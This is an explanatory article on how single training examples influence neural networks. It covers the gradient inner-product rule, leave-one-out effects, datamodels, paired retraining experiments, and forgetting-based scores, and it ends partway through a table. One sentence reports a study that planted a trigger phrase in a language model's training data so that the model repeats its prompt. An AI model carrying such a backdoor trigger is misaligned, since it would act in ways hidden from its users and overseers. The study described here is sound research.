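# How single training examples shape a neural network during training

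## What one training example does to a network

Training data influence analysis is the study of how individual training examples change the resulting model. It grew out of statistics, where one stray measurement can tilt a line that otherwise fits the data well, and it now extends to neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers use it to find wrongly labeled data and to explain why a model made a particular mistake. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe the aim as apportioning credit and blame for a model's behavior among its training examples. They note that under gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, an example can affect the model only through its gradient.

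### Weights, loss and gradients

A neural network is a function whose output depends on its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and on many adjustable numbers called weights. A training example is one item of the training data, such as a photograph labeled "horse" or a passage of text. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the right answer on an example, so lower is better.

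The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Together the entries point in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, then repeats the process with a new gradient. The learning rate sets the length of each move. A rate of 0.3 adjusts the weights three times as powerfully as a rate of 0.1, according to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*.

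Computing the gradient over a whole dataset for every move would cost too much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore takes a small random batch of examples at each step. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, so 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make an epoch of 20 steps. With weights $w_t$ at step $t$, learning rate $\eta$, a batch $B$ of $b$ examples, and $\ell(w,z)$ for the loss on example $z$, the step is

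$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{z \in B} \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

Each term in the sum is a per-example gradient. Its negative is the push that one example alone gives the weights at that moment, and the step is the average of these pushes over the batch. SGD computes all of them at the same weights $w_t$, so no example alters another's push within a step, though it can alter pushes in later steps by changing the weights.

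Pythia is a family of language models whose training data and intermediate states are public. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) count each sequence of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) as one example. Each batch holds 1,024 sequences, and training runs for 143,000 steps, so a single sequence is one of 1,024 terms in the sum for one of those steps. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. They come from steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then from every 1,000th step. At that later spacing, the model trains on about a million sequences between checkpoints.

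A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that an example's influence can change significantly with the seed and with the rest of the training set. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving it ten seeds at each of five model sizes. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for a widely used training library, warns that even with identical seeds, results may differ between software releases or types of processor.

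A training step splits into separate pushes from each example under plain SGD. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale each new step. An example's effect on the current update then also depends on earlier batches. Nishida and colleagues assume SGD for the split because the exact version is much more complicated. Momentum, a simpler method that also carries past gradients forward, creates the same dependence on earlier batches.

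### The inner-product rule

Suppose SGD takes one step on a single example $z$. What happens to the loss on some other item $q$? Call $q$ the query: the input on which one measures the effect. Write $g_z$ and $g_q$ for the two gradients at the current weights. The step changes the weights by $-\eta g_z$. For a small change in the weights, the loss on the query changes by roughly its gradient times that change:

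$$\ell(w_{t+1}, q) - \ell(w_t, q) \approx g_q \cdot (w_{t+1} - w_t) = -\eta\, g_q \cdot g_z$$

The dot denotes an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, the weight changes that reduce the loss on $z$ also, on balance, reduce the loss on $q$. If it is negative, the loss on $q$ rises, and if it is zero, the loss on $q$ does not change, to this order of approximation. In a batch of $b$ examples, each contributes its own inner product divided by $b$.

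Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) used this rule as the basis for a method of tracing influence in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. They call examples that lower the loss on a query proponents and those that raise it opponents, and they give proponents positive scores. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state the rule in the same form in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The sign convention varies between papers, so anyone reading a list of influence scores has to check which one it uses. In *D$^3$* (2026), a paper on scheduling data for language models, a more negative influence means a larger fall in the loss.

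A model with two weights illustrates the rule. Its output is $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, both weights start at zero, and the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$, where $y$ is the target. The gradient is the error times the input, $(f-y)\,(x_1,x_2)$. Suppose the model trains for one step, at learning rate 0.1, on the input (1, 0) with target 1. It outputs 0, so the error is −1 and the gradient is (−1, 0). The step moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0).

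| Query input | Query target | Query gradient | Inner product | Change by the rule | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 to 0.405 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | −1 | +0.1 | 0.5 to 0.605 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.5 |

The prediction for the query (1, 1) improves because the query shares its first input with the training example and its output needs to move in the same direction. The query (1, 0) with target −1 shares that input too, but its output needs to move in the opposite direction, so the same step makes its prediction worse. The output for the query (0, 1) stays the same because it depends only on $w_2$, which the step did not change.

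In this model the inner product is the product of three factors: the error on the training example, the error on the query, and the overlap between the two inputs. An example that the model already fits exactly therefore has no effect on the query, however similar the two inputs are. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives a similar three-part decomposition for classifiers, but measures similarity using the network's gradients instead of the overlap between inputs. In Ren's illustration, one training step on a handwritten 4, at a deliberately large learning rate, made the network assign more probability to "4" when shown a 9, but hardly changed its output for a 0. The 9 corresponds to the second row of the table because it looks similar to the training example but has a different correct answer.

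### How far off the rule is

The actual changes in the table are −0.095 and +0.105, while the rule predicts −0.1 and +0.1. Both actual changes are 0.005 higher than predicted because the loss curves upward and the rule treats it as a straight line. (The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature, and several methods for estimating influence use it.) The error shrinks with the square of the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, the rule predicts −0.01 for the first query, and the actual change is −0.00995. At a rate of 2, the rule is useless because it predicts that the loss will fall by 2 when it started at only 0.5. The output actually overshoots from 0 to 2, and the loss does not change.

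Because of curvature, two examples $z$ and $q$ can also affect each other's loss by different amounts. The rule predicts equal effects because the inner product is the same in either order, but *D$^3$* shows that this holds only to first order. Suppose the input (1, 1) has target 2 in the small model. A step on (1, 0) with target 1 lowers the loss on (1, 1) by 0.195, while a step on (1, 1) lowers the loss on (1, 0) by 0.18. The rule gives 0.2 for both.

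Real training steps are small enough for the rule to work well, at least where someone has checked. Garima and colleagues compared the predicted and actual change in loss at each step, using 100 test images and a network with 240,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. The correlation was 0.978. However, they had used lower learning rates and larger batches in their work on these digits to stabilize training, and the approximation is more accurate for small steps. The check also measured only the total change from each batch, so it gives little evidence about whether the rule divides that change correctly among the batch's examples.

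### After the step

Training takes thousands of steps, and each one starts from the weights left by the steps before it. In the two-weight model, the first step left the weights at (0.1, 0) and lowered the loss on the query (1, 1) to 0.405. Training next on (1, 0) with target −1 moves the first weight to −0.01 and raises the query's loss to 0.510. If the run had skipped the first example, the second would have moved the weight to −0.1 and raised the loss to 0.605. The weight is therefore 0.09 higher than it would have been, so nine tenths of the first example's original 0.1 change remains, even though the second example appears to have erased it.

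Training on the input (1, 0) again shrinks the difference between the two runs. Each further step on that input, whatever its target, multiplies the remaining difference by 0.9, so about half a percent is left after 50 steps. Steps on (0, 1) don't change the difference.

Later steps can also amplify a push, though not in the two-weight model at this learning rate. In a network with layers, the weights multiply one another, so a larger weight in one layer means a larger gradient in the next. The smallest such network is $f = u \cdot v \cdot x$. With $x$ and the target set to 1, both weights starting at 0.1 and the learning rate still 0.1, one step raises each weight by 0.0099. If one run takes this step, another skips it, and both then take ten more steps on the same example, the gap in each weight grows to 0.024. With enough training, both runs reach $u = v = 1$ and the gap disappears.

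Suppose the two-weight model trains on 50 copies of (1, 0) with target 1, in sequence. The first copy moves the weight by 0.1 and the last by less than 0.0006. If each copy is credited with the fall in loss at its own step, the first gets about 30,000 times as much credit as the last. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the same effect in real training, where copies in different batches can receive scores that differ by orders of magnitude. Yet removing any one of the 50 copies changes the final weight by the same tiny amount, because the other 49 move the weight almost as far.

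The rule can also become less accurate over long training runs. The terms it drops are negligible in a single step, but Ren grants that they can matter over many steps, and Barez and colleagues list errors that compound during training among the field's unsolved problems.

### How examples can differ

Training examples can push the network by different amounts. The length of an example's gradient measures the size of its push and limits the example's effect on a query, because the inner product of two gradients is never larger than the product of their lengths. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) uses such a bound, under a simplified continuous-time picture of training, to justify ranking examples by gradient length alone. However, an example with a long gradient may have little effect on a given query, because the effect also depends on the gradient's direction relative to the query's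 gradient. The training example in the table is a proponent for the first row and an opponent for the second.

The effect of a training example depends partly on when the network sees it, because the gradient depends on the current weights. The same passage of text produces a different update at step 1,000 than at step 100,000, when the network may already predict it well and the learning rate has usually dropped. How long the effect lasts depends on whether later batches keep changing the same weights.

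Replaceability is the hardest of these to judge from a gradient, since it depends on what else is in the training set. An example can give a large, well-aimed and lasting push and still make no difference to the finished model, if a near-copy would have given the same push a few steps later. Related examples can also have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. The direct way to find out whether a particular example made a difference is to train again without it and compare the two models. The difference between them is the leave-one-out effect.

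## Defining an example's effect and measuring it by retraining

The leave-one-out effect of an example is the difference between a model trained with the example and one trained without it. Training without it could mean deleting the example from the dataset and retraining with new random choices, or repeating one particular run with the example missing from a single batch. The difference could be measured in the models' loss on a query, their prediction for the example itself, or their weights. An effect that is large under some of these choices can be undetectable under others. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes that researchers should decide which quantity they want before choosing a method to approximate it.

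### Which outcome

Most work uses the loss on a query. Write $w_D$ for the final weights after training on the dataset $D$, and $D \setminus z$ for the dataset with example $z$ taken out. In the form that Hammoudeh and Lowd use, the leave-one-out effect of $z$ on the query $q$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z,q) = \ell(w_{D\setminus z},\,q) - \ell(w_D,\,q)$$

A positive value means that training on $z$ lowered the loss on $q$. The sign convention also varies here, even within one paper. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) subtract in this order to define the effect within a single run, but in the opposite order for the ordinary leave-one-out effect.

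If the query is the training example itself, the result is self-influence. For classifiers, the usual definition counts right answers instead of using the loss. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give it as

$$\mathrm{mem}(z) = \Pr[f_D(x)=y] - \Pr[f_{D\setminus z}(x)=y]$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the input and label of $z$, $f_D$ is a model trained on $D$, and the probabilities are over the random choices in training. Their example is a photograph of a cat mislabeled "chair". A model trained on the photograph can learn to answer "chair", but one trained without it will not, so the score is close to 1. A correctly labeled cat usually scores near 0, because a model can learn the same answer from the other cats in the training set. Feldman and Zhang estimated such scores for whole image datasets.

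Cross-influence is the same difference measured on another example, so $x$ and $y$ come from that example while $z$ is still the removed example.

Counting right answers is simple but coarse. Suppose training on $z$ raises a model's probability for the correct label of a query from 0.6 to 0.9. The loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11, but the cross-influence is zero because the model answers correctly both before and after.

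One can also subtract one set of final weights from the other. The idea comes from linear regression, where statisticians call it Cook's distance and each weight has a clear meaning. Weights in a neural network rarely have a clear meaning, and two networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function if their internal units are ordered differently.

### Which comparison

Training twice on the same data with different seeds gives two different models. The difference between a run with the example and a run without it therefore mixes the example's effect with the seed's. Averaging over many seeds separates them, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. The average effect is the right quantity for someone who cannot know the seed in advance, such as an attacker who plants examples in a dataset that others will train on.

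An example can also affect individual runs yet have an average effect of zero, for instance if it raises the loss on a query in half of all runs and lowers it by the same amount in the other half. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore try to predict how the whole distribution of outcomes depends on the data. They identify examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean.

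The alternative is to keep the seed fixed. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, start a second run from the same initial weights, feed it the same batches in the same order, and leave $z$ out wherever it would have appeared:

$$w'_{t+1} = w'_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{u \in B_t \setminus z} \nabla \ell(w'_t, u)$$

The divisor is still the original batch size, so the other examples in the batch count as much as before. Hara and colleagues take the difference in weights, $w'_t - w_t$, as the outcome and call it SGD-influence. It is defined at every step, so it applies to a half-trained network as well as a finished one.

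Wang and colleagues narrow the removal to one step and use the loss on a query at the end of training, step $T$, as the outcome:

$$\mathrm{TSLOO}_s(z,q) = \ell(w'_T,\,q) - \ell(w_T,\,q)$$

where $s$ is the step from which $z$ is missing. This is the trajectory-specific effect. If the run passes over the data only once, as is common for large language models, removing the example from one step and removing it from the whole run come to the same thing.

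In the two-weight model from the previous section, training on (1, 0) with target 1 and then with target −1 leaves a loss of 0.510 on the query (1, 1). Without the example with target 1, the loss is 0.605, so that example's effect is 0.095. If the order is reversed, training on both examples leaves a loss of 0.490. Leaving out the same example again gives 0.605, so its effect is 0.115. The average over the two orders is 0.105, which is not the effect in either run. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes the effect in one run from the average over runs. It estimates effects in one fixed run, and notes that averaging such effects over seeds recovers the usual average.

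Measuring each example's effect on a particular training run exactly requires one rerun per example. Hara and colleagues did this for training sets of 200 examples, using tiny networks with two eight-unit layers. They consider it demanding even for about 100 examples. A rerun can start at the step where the example first appears, but only if the original run saved everything needed to resume there, including any running averages in the optimizer.

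All of these comparisons remove one example from an otherwise complete dataset, so an example with a near-copy gets almost no credit. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit among the examples. It is defined by adding the examples to an empty training set one at a time, retraining after each addition, and recording how much the loss on the query falls when $z$ is added. The Shapley value of $z$ is the average of that fall over every possible order. For example, if a training set contains only two identical examples, and training on either or both lowers the loss by 1, each has a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a Shapley value of ½.

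The exact calculation can require training a model on every subset of the data, which is $2^n$ models for $n$ examples. A common shortcut samples random orderings of the examples. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, it usually needs about $n$ orderings, each requiring $n$ trainings. For 50,000 examples, that would still be about 2.5 billion trainings.

### Training on random subsets

Removing one example at a time is inefficient. CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 50,000 training photographs. Measuring each leave-one-out effect once would take 50,001 runs, and variation between seeds would obscure most of the results. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) instead removed a random half of the training set for each run. Every run then gives some information about every photograph, because each photograph was either included or removed.

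For each random half, they trained a network from scratch and recorded its margin on the query. The margin is the score that the network gives the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. Unlike a count of right answers, it registers changes in confidence. After many repetitions they fitted a linear model that predicts the margin from membership alone:

$$g(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

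The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the estimated effect of having example $i$ in the training set $S$. The fit minimizes the squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$, which pushes most coefficients to zero on the assumption that few examples matter to any one query. Fitting without the penalty on 300,000 training runs gave worse predictions than fitting with a well-chosen penalty on 10,000.

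Ilyas and colleagues call the fitted function a datamodel. Each query needs its own datamodel, but all queries can share the same pool of trained networks.

Researchers trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. Each network took 17 seconds on an A100, a processor for AI work, so training them all took about 59 days of one processor's time. The same number of leave-one-out runs would have given six per photograph. With random halves, about 150,000 runs include any given photograph and about as many leave it out.

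The datamodels predicted training outcomes accurately. On fresh random halves, the correlation between the predicted margin and the actual margin, averaged over 100 networks per half, was above 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues then removed photographs selected for their likely effect on a query, and the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.96. They also estimated that, for a fifth of 300 queries, removing fewer than 40 well-chosen photographs would make the network misclassify the query.

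However, these tests all used groups of between 10 and 1,280 photographs. Errors in individual coefficients can cancel when added together, so good predictions for groups do not guarantee that each coefficient is right.

The coefficients also depend on how much of the data each run keeps. For a photograph of a plane against a blue sky, runs that keep most of the dataset will contain plenty of similar planes, so no single one will seem to matter. If each run keeps a tenth, nearly all the similar planes are sometimes missing together, and the regression divides their joint effect among them. Small subsets therefore help identify large groups of related examples, while large subsets help identify the few photographs that an unusual query depends on. Ilyas and colleagues therefore fitted datamodels at several fractions, training almost four million networks across two datasets. A coefficient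 fitted on random halves measures an example's average effect in half-sized training sets, which may be quite different from the effect of removing it from the full set.

A simpler calculation uses the same kind of runs. It takes the average result of the runs that included an example and subtracts the average result of the runs that did not. Feldman and Zhang used this difference to estimate memorization. With random halves and unlimited runs, it equals the example's coefficient in an unpenalized regression on right and wrong answers, up to a constant factor.

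### Replacing one row of one batch

Training on random subsets gives an example's average effect over many models. Measuring its effect in one run requires training twice, which Speck and Shepard (2026) did for a small language model in *Learned, Then Lost*. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, with 124 million weights each, on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight seeds with four runs per seed. Every run lasted 9,536 steps, and each batch held 256 rows of 1,024 tokens. In three of the four runs for each seed, they replaced one row of the batch at step 200, when the learning rate reached its peak. The fourth run, which they call the twin, kept the original row.

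The new row contained one of three 194-token passages, surrounded by 830 tokens of text that was the same in every run. The first passage was about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr on a Beatles tour in 1964 and whose full name occurs four times in the training data. The second, in similar prose, was about a made-up Beatles session pianist named Gizmo Harrington. The third was a string of random characters. Speck and Shepard matched the two prose passages so that each changed the gradient of the whole batch by nearly the same amount, about 2.2% of the gradient's length.

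The design depends on the runs being identical until the replacement. To check this, Speck and Shepard computed a digital fingerprint of the weights at step 199. The fingerprint was the same for all four runs of a seed, on both machines they used, and different for each of the eight seeds. After that step, the only difference they introduced between the runs of a seed was the row.

They could not isolate the effect of the passage by comparing a run with its twin, because the twin had also not trained on the 830 surrounding tokens. Instead, they compared how well two of the altered runs predicted the Harrington passage. One had trained on it, and the other had trained on the Nicol passage in the same place. The table gives the average advantage of the run that trained on the passage, in nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms.

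| Passage | Advantage at step 249 | Advantage at the end | Smallest detectable effect at the end | 95% interval at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington (invented) | 0.0389 | 0.0095 | 0.0249 | −0.009 to 0.028 |
| Nicol (real) | 0.0437 | −0.0093 | 0.0792 | −0.067 to 0.048 |

The smallest detectable effect is the one that an experiment with eight seeds would detect four times out of five. The intervals are calculated from that figure and the number of seeds. At step 249, the run trained on the passage did better for every seed, so the network clearly learned something from a single exposure. At the end, neither advantage was distinguishable from zero.

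For the Harrington passage, this is good evidence of decay, since the early advantage of 0.039 lies well outside the final interval. But the interval still allows about 70% of that advantage to remain, so the result doesn't justify the word "lost" in the paper's title. The evidence for decay is weaker for the Nicol passage. Its final results varied so much between seeds that the experiment would probably have missed an advantage of the original size. The early advantage of 0.044 lies inside the final interval, so the passage's effect may have persisted in full.

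Speck and Shepard had not planned these measurements in advance. Both passages are about obscure Beatles musicians, so anything the network learned from one passage about the other cancels out of the comparison. The advantage is what the network gained from this passage over a similar one, and a comparison with unrelated text might have given a larger number.

The row as a whole did have a lasting effect. At the end of training, one group of altered runs still differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had not been trained on, and the difference had the same sign for all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute this to a drift that the altered runs share. Anyone who compared each run only with its twin could easily have mistaken the difference for a lasting memory of the passage.

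### Far apart in weights, close in loss

The weights moved farther from the twin's as the advantage in the table faded. For the Harrington runs, the straight-line distance from the twin was 1.4 at step 249, when the advantage was large, and 237 at the end, when the advantage was no longer detectable. The final distance averaged 235 over all 24 altered runs. Two twins with different seeds were 533 apart, so replacing one row moved the weights 44.1% as far, on average, as changing the seed.

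Speck and Shepard also measured the loss barrier between each run and its twin. They mixed the two sets of weights in 21 proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and measured each mixture's loss on text that no model had trained on. The barrier is the most this loss rises above a straight line between the losses of the two original models. A low barrier means the two networks lie in the same valley of the loss. The barrier averaged 0.148 nats between an altered run and its twin and 4.93 nats between two runs with different seeds, a ratio of 3.0%.

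The 44.1% is a lower bound because networks from different seeds can arrange similar units in a different order, which inflates the distance between them. Lining up the units would shrink that distance. The 3.0% needs care because the barrier between seeds is already high in the range that the loss normally covers, whereas distance has no comparable ceiling. Between two seeds, the mixed network's loss peaks at about 8.1 nats, while guessing evenly among all of GPT-2's tokens would give about 10.8. The barrier also describes the mixtures, so two networks with a low barrier between them could still answer a particular question differently.

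The row's content made almost no difference to how far the weights moved. At every checkpoint, the distances for the Nicol passage and the random characters were within 2% of those for the Harrington passage. Speck and Shepard preregistered only one comparison, between the barrier for the invented musician and the barrier for the real one. The difference was 0.007, below the smallest detectable difference of 0.032.

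Most of the final distance therefore seems to come from later training amplifying a small disturbance, whatever its content. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found the same sensitivity when they disturbed the weights directly. Even extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, but this sensitivity faded quickly. If gibberish moves the final weights as far as a biography does, weight distance is a poor measure of an example's influence on behavior.

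The experiment covers one model size, one injection step and one pair of prose passages. Step 200 is early in the run, and the effect of a row injected at step 9,000 would have had far less time to fade. More seeds would reduce the noise but not show whether other passages behave the same way. Speck and Shepard would use any further compute to test more passages, which takes as much compute per run as adding seeds.

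The main obstacle is the time retraining takes. Each run took 9.8 hours, and all 32 took about 315 hours. Doing 300,000 such runs one after another, the number used for the CIFAR-10 datamodels, would take more than 330 years.

Exact pairing may not always be worth the effort. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted a collection of documents into the training of OLMo 2, an open language model. The altered model was compared with an exact counterpart and with a model that had seen the data in a different random order. The average effect was 0.0221 nats per token in both comparisons, and detecting it took 13 pairs of documents with the exact counterpart and 14 with the other model. Averaging over many documents removes most of the seed's effect, but the seed matters more for a single document. On text that neither model had seen, the difference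 between two seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0075 nats per token, nearly as large as the final advantage of 0.0095 for the Harrington passage.

### Many experiments in one run

Paired runs need a whole training run for each question. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) combined ten experiments on training data in a single run. They retrained a version of OLMo 2 with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, after altering 1.8% of them. One experiment added texts about fictional entities, another added the answers to benchmark questions, and another planted a trigger phrase that made the model repeat its prompt. They measured a separate outcome for each experiment, such as accuracy on the leaked questions. The baseline for all ten was the original model, which had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the alterations. They did the same at three other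 sizes, up to 2.7 billion weights.

Five of the experiments were replications of earlier studies, and all five succeeded. In the leak experiment, answers that appeared four times raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and answers that appeared 144 times raised it by 19 points. Together, the ten experiments barely changed the model's performance on 10,000 benchmark questions that none of them involved. It scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the original model.

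Most of these experiments repeat a text many times or insert many related texts, so they measure the effect of groups of examples. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested single exposures by planting artificial strings that appeared only once in training, and some of these had a detectable effect on the finished model. However, a standard test that uses the loss to infer whether a passage was in the training data showed no signal for ordinary text seen once.

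Experiments can share a training run only if they don't affect each other's outcomes. Bordt and Pawelczyk call a set of experiments independent if the distribution of each one's outcome doesn't depend on which of the others are present. Checking this directly would require the separate runs that the method is meant to avoid, so they use a shorter test. They train a saved checkpoint for a few more steps, with about 1% of the data coming from one experiment, and then measure the outcomes of all ten. They do this for each experiment and once more with all of them together. The resulting grid shows how much each experiment's data shifts every other experiment's outcome.

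They first tested a case where they expected interference. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge set by 6.2 percentage points, and many other pairs of benchmarks affected each other. Among the ten experiments, every effect of one on another was small and statistically insignificant.

This is reasonable evidence against strong, immediate interference. However, training for a few steps from one checkpoint could miss an interaction that builds up over 100,000 steps or occurs only early in training. The test also does not suit one of the ten experiments, which examines whether the model can complete, word for word, texts it never saw in full. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behavior. For single examples, that rules out putting near-copies in the same run, because each would hide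 the other's effect.

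## Recording how each example is learned and forgotten

An ordinary training run already computes the network's output on every example it trains on. Saving those outputs adds almost no computation compared with a second run, and they show when the network learned each example and whether it later forgot it. This record cannot measure an example's leave-one-out effect, because it includes no run without that example. Researchers have mostly used such records to sort examples into easy and hard, find wrong labels and choose examples that a later run can skip.

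### Loss curves

The most basic record is the loss on each example over time. The training program already computes the loss of every example in a batch just before the update, so it can save those values. For CIFAR-10 over 200 epochs, this gives ten million numbers, or about 40 megabytes. However, the losses within an epoch come from different weights, since the network is less trained at the start of the epoch than at the end. Computing the loss on all the examples at each checkpoint takes extra time, but it allows them to be compared at the same weights. It is also the only way to get a curve for a language model that passes over its data once, because each passage appears in only one batch.

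The average loss can fall while the loss on some examples rises. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks the loss on pairs of sentences that several people had labeled. LoRA fine-tunes a pretrained model by training a small number of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed. The loss fell on pairs whose labelers agreed, leveled off on ambiguous pairs and rose on the pairs they disagreed on most. The link between disagreement and learning had the same direction in all 25 combinations of model, dataset and settings, and was statistically significant in 21 of them after correction for multiple tests.

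### Forgetting events

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) reduced each example's history to a series of right and wrong answers. A forgetting event occurs when the network misclassifies an example it had previously classified correctly. Testing every example after every update would take too much computation, so they checked each one only when it came up in a batch. For each example, their program stores whether the last answer was right and a running count of forgetting events. If the answer has gone from right to wrong, the program adds one to the count before updating the weights. The count is a lower bound because the network can forget an example and relearn it between two presentations.

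Suppose the task is to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two words. The network is right whenever it gives the correct word a probability above 0.5. Its record for one sentence over ten epochs might be:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct word | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
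| Answer | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right |

The answer goes from right to wrong at epochs 4 and 7, so the forgetting count is 2. The average probability, used as a confidence score, is 0.5. The network first gets the sentence right at epoch 3, but doesn't get it right consistently until epoch 8.

A sentence that the network got wrong in all ten epochs would have a forgetting count of zero, and so would one that it got right in all ten. Sorting by the raw count therefore puts the hardest examples next to the easiest. Toneva and colleagues avoid this by treating an example that the network never learned as forgotten infinitely often. They call an example unforgettable only if the network learned it and never lost it afterwards. Late learning also distorts the count, though less, because a sentence that the network first gets right at epoch 9 has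 only one epoch left in which to be forgotten.

The share of examples that were unforgettable under all five seeds varied widely between datasets: 91.7% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 31.3% for CIFAR-10. When Toneva and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, the MNIST share fell to 75.3%.

The forgetting counts seem to reflect the data more than the randomness of a single run. Across ten seeds, the average correlation between the counts from two runs was 0.89. In a control, Toneva and colleagues replaced the real updates with shuffled ones of similar size, and examples then had at most two forgetting events. They also gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 photographs random labels. None of the photographs whose labels changed was unforgettable, and they included all of the most forgotten examples.

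A model that generates data has no right or wrong answers, so forgetting must be defined differently than for a classifier. *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies models that produce synthetic rows for tables of personal or financial data. It counts a training row as memorized if a generated row is less than a third as far from it as from any other training row. A forget event is a change from memorized to not memorized. The 5% of rows that the model memorized most also switched between the two states more often than the others.

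Fang and colleagues tested how much such rows matter by retraining without them. On a dataset of census records, removing the most memorized tenth of the data lowered the share of generated rows that copied a training row from 31.3% to 19.4%. Removing a random tenth lowered it to 26.4%, but removing a random fifth lowered it only to 27.6%, so the measurements are noisy.

### Confidence and variability

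A right-or-wrong record treats a probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, kept the probabilities instead. With $p_e$ for the probability that the network gives an example's label after epoch $e$, and $E$ epochs in all, they compute

$$\text{confidence} = \mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \text{variability} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\mu)^2}$$

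The sentence in the table has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.24. Swayamdipta and colleagues also use correctness, the share of epochs in which the network was right. The sentence has a correctness of 0.6.

Plotting confidence against variability gives a map of the dataset. Most examples have high confidence and low variability, and Swayamdipta and colleagues call these easy to learn. Examples with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, because the network rarely gets them right. Those with high variability are ambiguous. The map separates examples the network never learned from those it learned and never forgot, even though both have a forgetting count of zero.

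Many of the hard-to-learn examples had wrong labels. In one example from WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank puzzles, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy, but Amy is labeled as the careless one. Confidence and variability were fairly stable across random seeds on this dataset, with average correlations of at least 0.75. But both scores depend on the model as well as the data, so an example can lie in a different region of the map for another model.

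### Scores from the first epochs

Forgetting counts take time to accumulate. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Toneva and colleagues, which lasted 200 epochs, the ranking of examples was reasonable after 25 epochs and stable after 75. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* proposes two scores that need less training. The GraNd score is the length of an example's gradient at a given time, averaged over several runs. The EL2N score replaces the gradient with the error in the network's output:

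$$\text{GraNd}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \ell(w_t,(x,y))\rVert, \qquad \text{EL2N}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(w_t,x) - y\rVert$$

Here $p$ is the list of probabilities the network gives the possible labels, and $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 and two wrong labels 0.2 and 0.1, the error $p - y$ is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and its length is about 0.37. Computing this length requires no gradient, and after a few epochs it approximates the gradient's length well.

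*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* averages each score over ten runs. Scores from a single network worked less well. Ten runs of 20 epochs take as much computation as one full run of 200, so the scores save computation only if several later runs use them. The same scores also worked for networks with other architectures and settings.

### Training on fewer examples

Researchers mainly tested these records by removing part of the data, training again from scratch and comparing accuracy on new examples. They removed the lowest-scoring examples when testing forgetting counts and early errors, and kept the most variable third of the data when testing variability.

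| Record | Source | Dataset | Share removed | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting count | Toneva and colleagues | MNIST | 80% | about none |
| Forgetting count | Toneva and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 30% | about none |
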